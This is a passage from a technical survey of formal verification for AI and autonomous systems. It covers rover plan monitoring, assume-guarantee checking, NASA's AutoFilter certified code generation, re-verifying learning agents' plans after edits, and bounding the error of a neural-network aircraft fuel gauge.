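A preliminary version of the system, which did not generate tests automatically, had already found a deadlock and a data race. The race involved a variable that threads used to communicate. The controller's developer had suspected but not confirmed a problem there. The trace showed the pattern of reads and writes clearly enough for the developer to redesign the communication.

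The properties were easy to derive because the controller was an interpreter, so each plan largely specified its own correct execution. Artho and colleagues expected this to be harder for other kinds of software. They also left some of the plan language's rules unchecked. In one example, no property required a drive to start only once. The monitor recorded only when tasks started, ended or failed, so it could not detect an error in the middle of a task if the error left these events unchanged.

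### Checking one component at a time

A monitor cannot rule out errors in other runs, and a model checker may run out of memory before it has explored a whole controller. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) worked on assume-guarantee reasoning, which divides the task by checking components separately, using assumptions about how the rest of the system behaves. A component often needs such assumptions because it was designed to work only in certain environments.

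Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that component M satisfies property P as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption A. The simplest rule, as Brat, in *Software Verification for Space Applications*, presented it, is

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together and "true" means that no assumption is necessary.

A simplified rover controller shows how the rule works. Let M₁ be the thread that sends commands to the wheels, and M₂ the thread that interprets the plan. The required property P is that the wheels never receive a new drive command during a drive. M₁ forwards every command immediately, so it can guarantee P only under the assumption A that M₂ waits for a report that one drive has finished before it orders another. The first check is that M₁ satisfies P under A, and the second is that M₂ satisfies A. If both succeed,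 P holds for the two threads together.

If each thread has 10,000 states, the pair can have up to 100 million. The assumption needs only two states, "driving" and "not driving", so each check covers around 20,000 combinations. This reduction depends on finding a simple assumption that is strong enough for the first check and weak enough to pass the second. Such assumptions are often difficult to find. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu described earlier work in which their group generated them automatically from design models.

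But a correct design does not guarantee correct code. Giannakopoulou, Pasareanu and Cobleigh, in *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, proposed using the method at different stages of development. Developers can reuse suitable assumptions found for the design to model-check the source code one component at a time. If they later replace a component, they can check the new one against the same requirements.

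No one can verify assumptions about the terrain or the hardware in advance, but the software can monitor them during operation and switch to a safe response if one fails. Run-time monitoring then protects a vehicle in use as well as helping developers find errors beforehand.

The Ames group later adapted its method of generating test plans for PLEXIL, a newer plan language that NASA used on the K10 rover and in other applications. In 2022, Chien still described run-time validation for autonomous spacecraft in general as an opportunity to extend existing methods.

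## AutoFilter: generated code with a machine-checked safety proof

Theorem proving was the strongest method available in 2005 because a proof can cover every run of the program itself. But researchers seldom used it on AI, since it needed a precise specification and an expert to guide the proof. Denney and Fischer also complained in *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* that finished proofs were hard to interpret and usually had no visible link to the code.

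### Interactive proofs with KIV

In the late 1990s, researchers used the Karlsruhe Interactive Verifier (KIV) to prove properties of knowledge-based systems. A person chooses the main steps of a proof, such as an induction, and KIV fills in most of the routine ones.

One of these proofs concerned diagnosis, where the task was to find a set of faults that explains all the observations and has no smaller subset that also does. The method starts with a set that explains all the observations and removes one fault at a time, as long as the remaining faults still explain them all. It stops when removing any one of the remaining faults would leave an observation unexplained.

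KIV generated four proof obligations for this method: it always stops, its result is part of the starting set, the result still explains everything, and removing any one fault from the result would spoil the explanation. The user proved all four with a few interventions, but these properties do not guarantee that the method accomplishes the task. Suppose a gauge reads 5 units too high, and fault A adds 5 to the reading, B adds 1 and C subtracts 1. Together the three faults explain the reading, and removing any one of them spoils the explanation, so the method stops with all three even though A alone would be enough.

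The method accomplishes the task if adding a fault to a set never makes the set explain less. With that assumption, the remaining proof took 14 steps, and the user had to intervene seven times. A failed proof can help the user find such an assumption, because the step KIV cannot complete indicates what is missing.

These results apply to any device that meets the assumption, so engineers can reuse the method without repeating the proof. They do not show that the facts about a particular device are right, such as that fault A adds 5. The work of writing a proof could also grow quickly, as it did for another diagnosis algorithm, where a one-page informal proof became several hundred machine-checkable steps.

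### Certifying each program instead of the generator

AutoFilter, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, generated code together with the material for its safety proof, so a person did not have to work on each proof. Menzies and Pecheur listed automatic programming among the techniques that AI researchers had pioneered. But the code AutoFilter generated was conventional numerical software, so the proofs did not have to deal with an AI's reasoning.

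AutoFilter wrote Kalman filters, which estimate a vehicle's position, attitude or speed from noisy sensors. A spacecraft's gyros, for example, gradually drift, and a star tracker can correct them. At each step the filter predicts the state and then adjusts the prediction to take account of a new measurement:

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − Hx̂⁻).

Here x̂⁻ is the predicted state, z is the measurement and H converts a state into the measurement it should produce. The gain K determines how much of the difference between z and Hx̂⁻ to add to the prediction. Suppose the filter predicts an angle of 10.0° with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1, and the star tracker measures 10.4° with a variance of 3. The gain is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so the new estimate is 10.1°.

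The user gave AutoFilter equations for the vehicle's motion, the sensors and the noise. AutoFilter matched them to templates, called schemas, and did any algebra needed to make a template fit, such as approximating a nonlinear equation with a linear one. It then filled in the templates, typically producing 300 to 800 lines of C or C++.

Proving AutoFilter itself correct was not feasible, according to Denney, Fischer and Schumann, in *Adding Assurance to Automatically Generated Code*, because it was too large and complex and kept changing. They certified each program it produced instead, checking four properties:

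- Every array index stays within the array's bounds.
- The program gives every variable a value before using it.
- The calculation uses every input.
- Certain matrices, such as those that record the uncertainty of the estimate, are symmetric.

One AutoFilter test case was a filter based on the requirements of Deep Space 1's attitude control system. It combined gyro and star-tracker readings to estimate six quantities, three for changes in attitude and three for gyro drift. The filter was reconstructed after the fact and was not the code that flew on the spacecraft.

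The templates contained code and annotations, which state what should be true at particular points in the program. The most important kind of annotation is a loop invariant, which holds at the start of every pass through a loop. Finding invariants usually takes an expert, but here experts had written them into the templates in general form, and AutoFilter filled in the details along with the code. The annotations added roughly 60 to 90 lines to the filter for each property other than array bounds.

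A second program, the obligation generator, then worked backwards through the annotated code and produced a formula for each condition required for safety. A simplifier shortened the formulas, and an automatic theorem prover tried to prove them. A proof checker could then check the resulting proofs.

### An array index inside a loop

This example simplifies one by Denney and Fischer. An array a has ten elements, numbered 0 to 9. A loop runs from i = 0 to i = 9 and stores i in a[9 − i]. The program then reads a[a[5]], using the value of one element as the index of another.

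The index 9 − i is easy to check. The read is harder, because its safety depends on what the loop stored in a[5]. The proof therefore needs an invariant, which is that every element filled so far contains a number from 0 to 9. In symbols, at the start of pass i,

∀j (10 − i ≤ j ≤ 9 → 0 ≤ a[j] ≤ 9).

This leads to four obligations:

| Point in the program | Obligation | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
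| Storing a value | If 0 ≤ i ≤ 9, then 0 ≤ 9 − i ≤ 9 | Simple arithmetic |
| Start of the loop | The invariant holds for i = 0 | The loop has not filled any elements yet |
| End of each pass | If the invariant holds for i, it holds for i + 1 after the program stores the value | The new element contains i, which is between 0 and 9 |
| Reading a[a[5]] | If the invariant holds for i = 10, then 0 ≤ a[5] ≤ 9 | The loop has filled all ten elements |

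To get the third obligation, the generator takes the invariant for i + 1 and replaces a[j] with "i if j = 9 − i, and otherwise the old a[j]". The result is what must hold before the assignment. If the loop mistakenly ran to i = 10, the index would reach −1, so the first obligation would be false and a sound prover could not prove it.

Another tool explained such proofs in English, with references to line numbers, to make them easier to interpret. A browser highlighted the lines of code that each proof obligation came from, which provided some of the traceability that aviation software standards require.

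### How many obligations the provers proved

Denney and colleagues reported the following numbers of obligations for the Deep Space 1 filter and for one from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station:

| Property | Deep Space 1 filter (431 lines) | Docking filter (755 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Array bounds | 1 | 4 |
| Values set before use | 74 | 71 |
| Use of all inputs | 21 | 28 |
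| Matrix symmetry | 865 | 480 |

They wrote that the prover E-Setheo had proved all the obligations, in about 14 minutes for the first filter and 10 for the second. However, Denney, Fischer and Schumann reported in *Using Automated Theorem Provers to Certify Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* that one input-usage obligation for each filter was false, because the specifications did not use every element of the initial state. Denney and Fischer later reported the same two failures but attributed them to the cautious wording of the property. They said that an unprovable obligation did not necessarily mean the program would fail, so someone had to decide whether the unused values mattered.

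The second paper also covered two programs for analysing Hubble images that AutoFilter's sister system, AutoBayes, had generated. After the fullest simplification there were 1,987 valid obligations, and one version of E-Setheo proved them all. Without simplification, the provers proved only about two-thirds of the obligations.

Some of the difficult obligations look trivial to a person. For example, changing the numbers on the diagonal of a symmetric matrix leaves it symmetric, but E-Setheo could not prove this for a 2 × 2 matrix with two changes. Another prover, SPASS, could, but it failed on a 3 × 3 matrix or with a third change. The real programs had matrices of up to 6 × 6 with 36 changes. These proofs are difficult because each change is the same kind of replacement as in the loop example. It adds another "if this element, then the new value, otherwise the old one", and the prover has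 to work through the nested cases.

The simplifier got round such problems with rules that contained mathematical knowledge. One rule used the fact that A + BCBᵀ is symmetric whenever A and C are, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The proof takes one line:

(A + BCBᵀ)ᵀ = Aᵀ + BCᵀBᵀ = A + BCBᵀ.

A Kalman filter updates its uncertainty with a formula of this form, so the rule removed the need for the prover to do that calculation element by element. Proofs for a new filter could then run automatically, but only because experts had already put their knowledge into the templates and simplification rules. A new type of algorithm or property could require more expert work.

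High success rates can also be misleading. SPASS proved 99.5% of the obligations to show that values are set before use, leaving three of 582 unproved. Denney, Fischer and Schumann pointed out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification* that a program gets its certificate for a property only if the prover proves every obligation, so a few hard ones can prevent several certificates.

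The group also ran the static analyser PolySpace on the same filters. It took about 22 minutes on the Deep Space 1 filter, whereas generating the code and proving the first three properties took about two minutes. The times are not directly comparable, because PolySpace checked for more kinds of error and had to analyse the code without annotations. It tended to give many false alarms on complicated array accesses.

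### Who checks the prover

Automatic provers are complicated programs, and several that had entered competitions later turned out to be unsound, meaning they could "prove" false statements. AutoFilter's designers therefore wanted the certificate to be reliable even if the code generator or the prover had errors. In their design, people had to trust only the safety property definitions, the obligation generator and the proof checker. They kept the obligation generator simple enough to verify by reading it.

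This list omits the simplification rules and the 44 fixed axioms about arithmetic, arrays and matrices that the proofs also used. A false axiom could make an unsafe program provable. The group noted that people could inspect the rules or prove them one by one. The certificate applied only to the source code, so a compiler error could still make the running program unsafe.

The proof checker was the least developed part in 2004. Most high-performance provers did not record their reasoning in enough detail for anyone to check it. The group found one exception, IVY, whose checker had its own machine-checked proof of correctness, but IVY relied on Otter, an older and weaker prover. IVY handled all the array-bounds obligations, 89.2% of those about setting values before use and 65.0% of those about inputs. There was therefore no complete set of checked proofs to support E-Setheo's perfect score.

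A year later, in *Practical Proof Checking for Program Certification*, Sutcliffe, Denney and Fischer tried a different approach on 109 of the harder obligations. Together, the provers EP and SPASS found 131 proofs, covering 83 of the obligations. A checking program turned each proof step into a small, separate problem and gave it to Otter, which the researchers trusted because it had barely changed since 1996. The largest proof required 3,493 of these checks, but most proofs took less than 30 seconds.

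The checker accepted 129 of the 131 proofs. In the other two, Otter failed on a trivial step, which amounted to showing that a very long statement implies "not not" the same statement. The checker could only partly check the 83 proofs from SPASS, because SPASS did not record how it had converted the original formulas into the form it used. Checking was still practical for proofs of this size.

### Safe code and accurate estimates

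None of the four properties concerns how accurate the estimate is. Suppose a mistake in a template halved the gain, so that the filter in the earlier example used 0.125 instead of 0.25. The filter would estimate 10.05° instead of 10.1° and keep making corrections that were too small. Its indices would still stay in bounds, it would still use every input, and its matrices would still be symmetric. Denney and colleagues said that their proofs did not remove the need for testing. The symmetry proofs also ignored rounding errors.

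A separate project did try to prove that the estimates were as accurate as possible. *Certifying Optimality of State Estimation Programs*, published in 2003 by Roşu, Venkatesan and colleagues, presented a prototype that could certify three types of Kalman filter. The program for the simplest filter was eight lines long, but its specification, annotations and hints for the prover brought the total to about 300. From these, the prover generated and checked more than 100,000 basic steps in about a minute. The researchers wrote the hints by hand, although they had begun to adapt AutoFilter to produce them.

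The specification needed about 45 axioms, including both definitions and assumptions. One assumption was that the noise in the sensors was independent of the noise in the vehicle's motion. Textbook proofs often left such assumptions unstated because experts readily accepted them, so Roşu and colleagues had to discover them as they went. They came to regard this as an unexpected benefit, because users could then see exactly when the filter's estimate would be optimal.

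The result still depends on assumptions. One of them, that the best estimate is a linear combination of the predicted state and the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, is a large part of what makes a Kalman filter optimal. The proof also covered only AutoFilter's intermediate code, before its translation into C++. If the real sensors are noisier than specified in the equations, even a filter that has been proved correct can give poor estimates.

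### Proofs written by AI

AI can now write proofs far larger than any in these projects. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). AutoFilter's designers had relied on the same principle, that a proof accepted by a reliable checker can be trusted regardless of what found it.

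Before anyone can prove a program correct, someone has to decide what it should do, whereas mathematicians already agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says. Specifying an eight-line Kalman filter took about 45 axioms, including some that experts had not thought to write down. If AI takes over most of the proving, correct specifications are likely to become scarcer than proofs.

AI can also help write specifications, as Specula does for existing code. But a specification based on the code may repeat the programmer's mistakes. AutoFilter's two false obligations raised the question of whether the filter should have used the whole initial state, and a specification based on the code cannot settle questions like that.

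## Agents that learn: verifying a plan again after each change

A learning agent changes its plan while it works, so earlier proofs about the plan may no longer hold. Pecheur suggested verifying each change on board, which would require a very quick check.

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Diana Gordon (2000) looked for ways to shorten or avoid the new check. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a person or let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had asked how an agent could avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation. Gordon thought the law was too general to implement directly, and used narrower properties such as "never delete a user's file".

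### Plans, properties and edits

Gordon represented each plan as a finite automaton, which is a set of states connected by transitions. Each transition lists the actions that lead from one state to the next, which can include other agents' actions. In each state the agent chooses an allowed action, and the plan determines the next state. The agents run indefinitely, so an execution is an endless sequence of actions.

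In her main example, one rover collects samples and data on a planet and passes them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander transmits data to Earth. To check how the three work together, a program combines their plans into a joint plan, with one state for each combination of the agents' states. A model checker then searches the joint plan for violations.

She considered two kinds of properties, invariance and response. An invariance property forbids an action or a combination of actions. For example, □¬(deliver ∧ transmit) means that the lander never transmits while the second rover is delivering to it. A response property, □(p → ◇q), means that whenever a trigger p occurs, a response q eventually follows.

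The agents learn by making one small change to a plan at a time and keeping the change if the plan performs well enough. A change can remove an action from a transition, add one, or move one to another transition that starts from the same state. Removing a transition's only action deletes the transition, and adding an action where there was no transition creates one.

### Edits that need no new check

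Gordon proved that removing actions or transitions from a plan preserves every property of the kind she considered. A plan satisfies such a property if every execution it allows satisfies it. An edit that only removes actions or transitions allows no new executions, so every execution of the new plan has already passed the check.

The edit preserves response properties even if it deletes a transition on the way from a trigger to its response, because the executions that used that transition disappear with it. A plan with no executions left satisfies every property, so the learner also has to check that the plan can still do something.

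The proof does not extend to branching-time requirements, such as the earlier one that a healthy valve can always reach high flow. Deleting a transition could remove the only path to high flow.

Adding an action carries no such guarantee, because it can create new executions. Moving an action is safe in some cases, as the following invented joint plan for one rover and a lander shows:

| State | Joint action | Next state |
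|---|---|---|
| Receiving (start) | Rover waits, lander pauses | Receiving |
| Receiving (start) | Rover delivers, lander receives | Transmitting |
| Transmitting | Rover waits, lander transmits | Receiving |
| Ground test | Rover delivers, lander transmits | Receiving |

The "ground test" state is left over from before the launch. It allows transmitting while receiving, but no transition leads to it, so the plan satisfies "never transmit while receiving". The plan also satisfies the response property that the lander eventually transmits after every delivery.

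Learning might change where the second row leads. If a delivery leads back to "receiving", the action joins a transition that already exists in the first row. No new state or action becomes reachable, so the lander still never transmits while receiving. If a delivery leads to "ground test", the rover can deliver again while the lander transmits, which breaks the rule. This edit adds no forbidden action to the plan, but it makes an existing one reachable.

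Gordon proved that a type of edit is certain to preserve invariance properties if and only if it can never make a previously unreachable action reachable. Moving an action to a new destination meets this condition if a transition to that destination already exists, or if the action now leads back to the state it started from.

Response properties are harder to preserve. After the harmless-looking edit in the example, the rover can keep delivering forever while the lander never transmits. Another theorem rules out a guarantee for any type of edit that can introduce a new execution with an endlessly repeating part, because the repetition may leave out the response. Every kind of move can do this. The results for a single plan are therefore:

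| Edit | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or transition | Always preserved | Always preserved |
| Move an action to an existing transition, or back to the same state | Always preserved | Check again |
| Move an action to a new transition | Check again | Check again |
| Add an action or transition | Check again | Check again |

If each agent has its own plan and changes it separately, only removals stay safe, and the guarantee for moves no longer holds. In Gordon's example, the lander must switch from its transmitting state to its receiving state when the second rover picks up a load. Suppose the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state instead. This change would be safe in a single plan, but here it lets the team reach a combination of states in which the rover is about to deliver and the lander can still transmit.

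### Rechecking only what changed

For the other edits, Gordon wrote algorithms that use the results of the previous check. In her larger experiments, three agents each had a 45-state plan and there were 12 possible joint actions, so the table for the joint plan had 45³ × 12 = 1,093,500 entries. Changing one entry in one agent's plan affects only the 45² = 2,025 joint entries that involve the same state and action, so the program updates only those.

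The new search starts from the joint states that contain the changed state and were reachable before. It follows the changed action first, then continues as normal. For an invariance property, it can stop at any state the earlier search visited, because everything beyond that state has already passed. For a response property, it must continue past those states, because a new route to one may contain a trigger that still needs a response. In the worst case, either search can take as long as a full check.

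Much quicker tests exist for adding an action to an existing transition in a single plan. This edit makes no new states reachable, so for an invariance property the program only needs to check whether the added action is forbidden. For a response property, the program rejects any action that is a trigger. If the transition's existing actions are all responses, the new action must also be a response, because an earlier trigger may depend on that transition for its response.

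The response test never accepts an edit that breaks the property, but it can reject a harmless one. For example, it rejects an edit that lets the lander pause where it previously had to transmit, even if the lander always transmits at the next step, because the test checks only one transition.

### How much time the methods saved

Gordon timed the algorithms on randomly generated plans with 25 or 45 states per agent. She used five invariance properties and five response properties, with six runs for each. The average times for the 45-state plans were:

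| Edit | Property | Task | From scratch | Using earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change any transition | Invariance | Rebuild the joint plan | 0.193 s | 0.0006 s |
| | | Check it | 0.212 s | 0.0005 s |
| | Response | Rebuild the joint plan | 0.587 s | 0.0018 s |
| | | Check it | 0.183 s | 0.091 s |
| Add an action to an existing transition | Invariance | Check the plan | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s |
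| | Response | Check the plan | 2,870 s | 0.000006 s |

The paper's claim of a half-billion-fold speedup comes from the last row. That comparison overstates the quick test's advantage, because the full check took 48 minutes largely because it looked for every violation, finding an average of 12,553 per run, while the quick test only accepts or rejects the edit. In the first four rows, where no edit broke a property, the full response check took 0.183 seconds. The quick test would still be about 30,000 times faster than that.

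The general method, which rechecks from the point of change, saved much less time on response properties. It halved the checking time when no edit broke a property. When edits did break properties, it took 2,424 seconds instead of 2,870, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The quick response test also gave many false alarms. It rejected about 22 of the 30 edits at each plan size. False alarms made up 33% of all its results for the 25-state plans and 50% for the 45-state plans, so at the larger size about two-thirds of the rejected edits were harmless. Gordon argued that this mattered little, because an agent could try a long series of edits in less time than one full check. That is reasonable if many different edits would work equally well. If the agent needs a particular edit, it can run the slower check after a rejection, as she also suggested.

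These error rates may not apply to real plans. To make sure that the response properties held at the start, Gordon generated plans in which the trigger never occurred. An edit could then break a property only by adding a trigger, so any edit rejected only because a response was missing was a false alarm. In a plan with many triggers, more of those rejections would probably be correct.

She also tried the methods on the rover example, where they saved significant time, and on an agent that learned to play a board game. But the methods could not handle plans with random choices or deadlines, such as having to respond within ten seconds. Her work also did not settle how to repair a plan that failed, or whether the methods would still save time if an agent made several edits at once.

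### Neural networks after retraining

Gordon's results require a finite plan that a program can read and a known list of possible edits. A neural network's behaviour depends on all its weights together, and a single training step can change most of them slightly. Unlike deleting a transition, such a step does more than remove behaviour, and a checker cannot skip most of the network afterwards.

Some newer methods nevertheless reuse earlier verification work when they check a retrained network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, a 2025 paper, describes how a verifier often splits a difficult question about a network into cases, and splits those again, which produces a tree. For a new network with the same architecture and similar weights, the verifier can use the old tree to decide which cases to split. As with Gordon's incremental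 algorithms, the new version still needs a check.

The savings from reuse can be small for neural networks. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied the easier problem of reusing parts of a proof for different questions about the same network. They found that in some cases reuse was very unlikely to save time. Their tool, which decides when reuse is worthwhile, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

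*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) is closer to Gordon's safe edits, because it proves in advance that certain changes are harmless. It calculates a range for each weight such that any network within those ranges avoids a given list of unsafe actions. Training can then use any algorithm. After each step, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit, so the original proof still applies.

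The proof concerns a network that gives each action a probability and always takes the most probable one. Suppose M actions are safe in a particular state. It is enough to show that their combined probability is always more than

M/(M + 1).

At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), and the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. Two safe actions, for example, must have a combined probability above 2/3. The program calculates a lower bound on the combined probability for all weights within the ranges, and makes the ranges as wide as it can while keeping the bound high enough.

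Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes. They trained agents on one map and retrained them on another with the holes in different places. All the retrained agents learned to cross the new map. On the old map, 10% of episodes were safe after ordinary retraining, 60% after a common method that discourages changes to important weights, and 100% after SafeAdapt.

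The guarantee covers only the old map, so it would not stop an agent from falling into a hole that exists only on the new one. It also requires a finite list of states and covers only actions that are immediately unsafe, whereas Gordon's methods could also check that a response eventually follows. The permitted ranges may not contain a network that can do the new task well. On an 8 × 8 map, performance on the new task fell slightly.

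Larger networks make the ranges harder to calculate. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed the method that SafeAdapt builds on and applied it to image recognition and to text classifiers based on large language models. In these larger tests they retrained only a final layer. They guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the original task, but they estimated accuracy from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. They also warned that the bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers with little or no room to change.

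## Neural networks fixed before use: bounding the error of an aircraft fuel gauge

A neural network is easier to verify if it stops learning before it is used. Its weights are then fixed, so the same inputs always give the same output, and engineers can analyse it as a mathematical function without knowing anything about its training. Zakrzewski argued in a patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, that certifying such a network should be no harder than certifying a look-up table. The patent's main example is aircraft fuel gauges.

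### Why use a network to measure fuel

An aircraft's fuel cannot be weighed in flight, but sensors can measure the pressure at several points in the tank. The readings for a given amount of fuel change as the aircraft rolls and pitches, because the fuel surface moves relative to the sensors. Engineers can calculate what the sensors should read for a known amount of fuel, but there may be no formula for the calculation the gauge needs, which is the amount of fuel from the readings.

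One solution is a look-up table, which stores the answer for a grid of input values and interpolates between them. The table grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten values for each of six inputs, it needs a million entries. A network can replace it with far fewer numbers. Zakrzewski considered networks with one hidden layer, which calculate

f(x) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ γ(bᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ xⱼ).

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, and γ is an S-shaped function such as the hyperbolic tangent. Training determines the other numbers. With n inputs and p hidden neurons there are np + 2p + 1 of them, so a network with six inputs and 20 hidden neurons has only 161.

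Speed is another advantage. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) compared a small network with a statistical method that estimates the fuel by repeated random sampling. The network took about six millionths of a second per estimate, while the statistical method took 26 seconds on average and sometimes failed to reach an accurate answer.

Good results at test points do not limit a neural network's error between them. Suppose the error is 0.2 sin(100πx). Tests at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on would all find an error of zero, but halfway between them the error is ±0.2. A network can behave like this if training has fitted it too closely to its examples. An interpolated table's output between grid points always stays between the smallest and largest of the surrounding entries, so it cannot oscillate this way. Zakrzewski considered this the only real difference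 between networks and tables for certification.

### Bounding the error between grid points

The error in this example can go undetected between the test points only because it changes very fast, by up to 63 per unit of x. If engineers can prove that the error changes more slowly, they can bound how far it rises between test points. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, used this idea to compare a network with the table it was meant to replace. The method measures the error at every point of a uniform grid, then uses the maximum rates of change of the network and the table to bound the error everywhere else.

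A limit on a function's rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant. For the network it follows directly from the weights:

K = γ′ₘₐₓ Σᵢ |wᵢ| √(Σⱼ vᵢⱼ²),

where γ′ₘₐₓ is the steepest slope of γ, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. Take a network with one input and two neurons. The first has an input weight of 1.5 and an output weight of 2, and the second has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of −1. The output can then change by at most 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4 per unit of input. If the table changes by at most 1 per unit, the error (the difference between them) changes by at most 5.

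With a grid spacing of 0.01, no input is more than 0.005 from a grid point. The error can therefore exceed the largest error on the grid by at most 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. If the largest error on the grid is 0.12, the error is at most 0.145 anywhere in the range, so a finite number of tests is enough to prove a bound for infinitely many inputs.

The patent tightened the bound by using all the corners of each grid cell together. Suppose the errors at two neighbouring points are 0.10 and 0.12. The error can rise by at most 5 per unit from the left point, but it also has to come back down to 0.12 by the right point. The highest value it can reach is

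(0.10 + 0.12)/2 + 5 × 0.01/2 = 0.135.

Measuring the slope of the error at the grid points helps further. If the slope is 2 at both points and can change by at most 100 per unit, the patent's formula gives

0.11 + 2 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.01²/4 = 0.1225.

If the bound is still too loose, the engineer can use a finer grid. Another option is to calculate a separate Lipschitz constant for each cell, since most neurons do not reach their steepest slope within any one small cell. All these calculations require the inputs to stay within a fixed range. Software that uses a look-up table usually moves an out-of-range input to the nearest allowed value, and Zakrzewski proposed doing the same for the network.

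*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the approach to networks built from polynomials, which could replace look-up tables in flight control. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying a software tool based on these methods.

The main weakness is how quickly the grid grows as inputs are added. With 101 points per axis, one input needs 101 tests, two need 10,201, and six need about 10¹². At a million tests per second, six inputs would take 12 days and ten would take about 3.5 million years. With the same spacing, each added input also weakens the result, because the centre of a cell is farther from its corners. If the error still changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the simple margin grows from 0.025 with one input to about 0.035 with two and 0.061 with six.

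### Estimating fuel from noisy sensors

A network that replaces a table is simpler to verify, because the table gives the right answer for every input. A network that estimates fuel directly from sensors has no such table, and its inputs contain noise. Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, converted this problem into the simpler one.

The conversion starts from the physical state of the tank instead of the sensor readings. In the patent's example, the state x consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel, its temperature and the size of the acceleration. A simulation calculates two things from the state: the readings that perfect sensors would give, ψ(x), and the true amount of fuel, φ(x). If the noise is ζ, the network receives ψ(x) + ζ, and its error splits into two parts:

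f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x) = [f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)] + [f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))].

The first part, the error without noise, depends only on the state, so the grid method can bound it by testing a grid of states. The network's Lipschitz constant limits the second part, the effect of the noise. If the network's output changes by at most 4 per unit change in its input, and the noise is at most 0.01 in size, the noise adds at most 0.04 to the error.

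A grid over the tank's state does not grow with the number of sensors, as a grid over the sensor readings would, so redundant sensors add little computation. It also avoids testing combinations of readings that no state of the tank could produce.

The guarantee depends on the simulation's accuracy, and Zakrzewski acknowledged that if the simulation describes the tank wrongly, a network trained and tested on it will be wrong too. The bound also assumes that the noise stays within its limits and the state within its range. One precaution is to widen the noise limits enough to cover any difference between simulated and real sensors, though this loosens the bound. Certification might then have to cover the simulation and the sensors as well as the network.

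The model could also be inadequate during sudden manoeuvres. According to another patent, *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, a single set of readings does not fully determine the state of the tank while the aircraft's attitude is changing, so a gauge that uses only current readings may become less accurate. A network could also use earlier readings, but a proof would then have to cover sequences of states, which would require a much larger grid.

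### Random samples instead of a grid

In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) proposed testing the network at random points to avoid the growth of the grid. The number of points needed does not depend on how many inputs the network has.

Suppose a network fails, meaning that its error is too large, on a fraction p of the inputs. The chance that N independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 99.9% confident that fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail, N has to be large enough that

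(1 − 0.001)ᴺ ≤ 0.001,

which gives N = 6,905, all of which must pass. A general formula known as the Chernoff bound, which estimates the failure rate however many samples fail, would require about 3.8 million samples for similar precision. Zakrzewski obtained the large saving by considering only the case with no failures.

Aviation needs much lower failure rates. It takes about 6.9 billion samples to show with the same confidence that fewer than one input in a billion fails. That many runs are feasible for a small network. At the speed Sidrane and colleagues later measured, the runs would take about 11.5 hours, not counting the time needed to simulate the sensor readings.

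The method gives up the guarantee for every input. If a fault affects one in 10,000 inputs, 6,905 random samples will miss it about half the time. The result also applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. If steep banking is rare in the samples but lasts several minutes on a particular flight, the gauge could be wrong for that entire time. Sidrane and colleagues objected that even a slightly wrong distribution undermines the safety claim. This objection is serious for a fuel gauge because the pilot may most need an accurate reading in the unusual conditions that are hardest to sample.

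### Splitting the inputs only where necessary

A uniform grid requires as much computation in easy regions as in difficult ones. In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, de Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009) used a more selective method, branch-and-bound, to find the inputs that give a fixed network's highest output. A learning agent needs these inputs to choose an action, but the same calculation can also bound a network's output for verification.

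The algorithm calculates a range for the output over a box of inputs. It discards the box if the upper end of that range is below the highest output found so far, and otherwise splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part. The ranges can be too wide, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

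Splitting reduces this problem, as a small network shows. Many later networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

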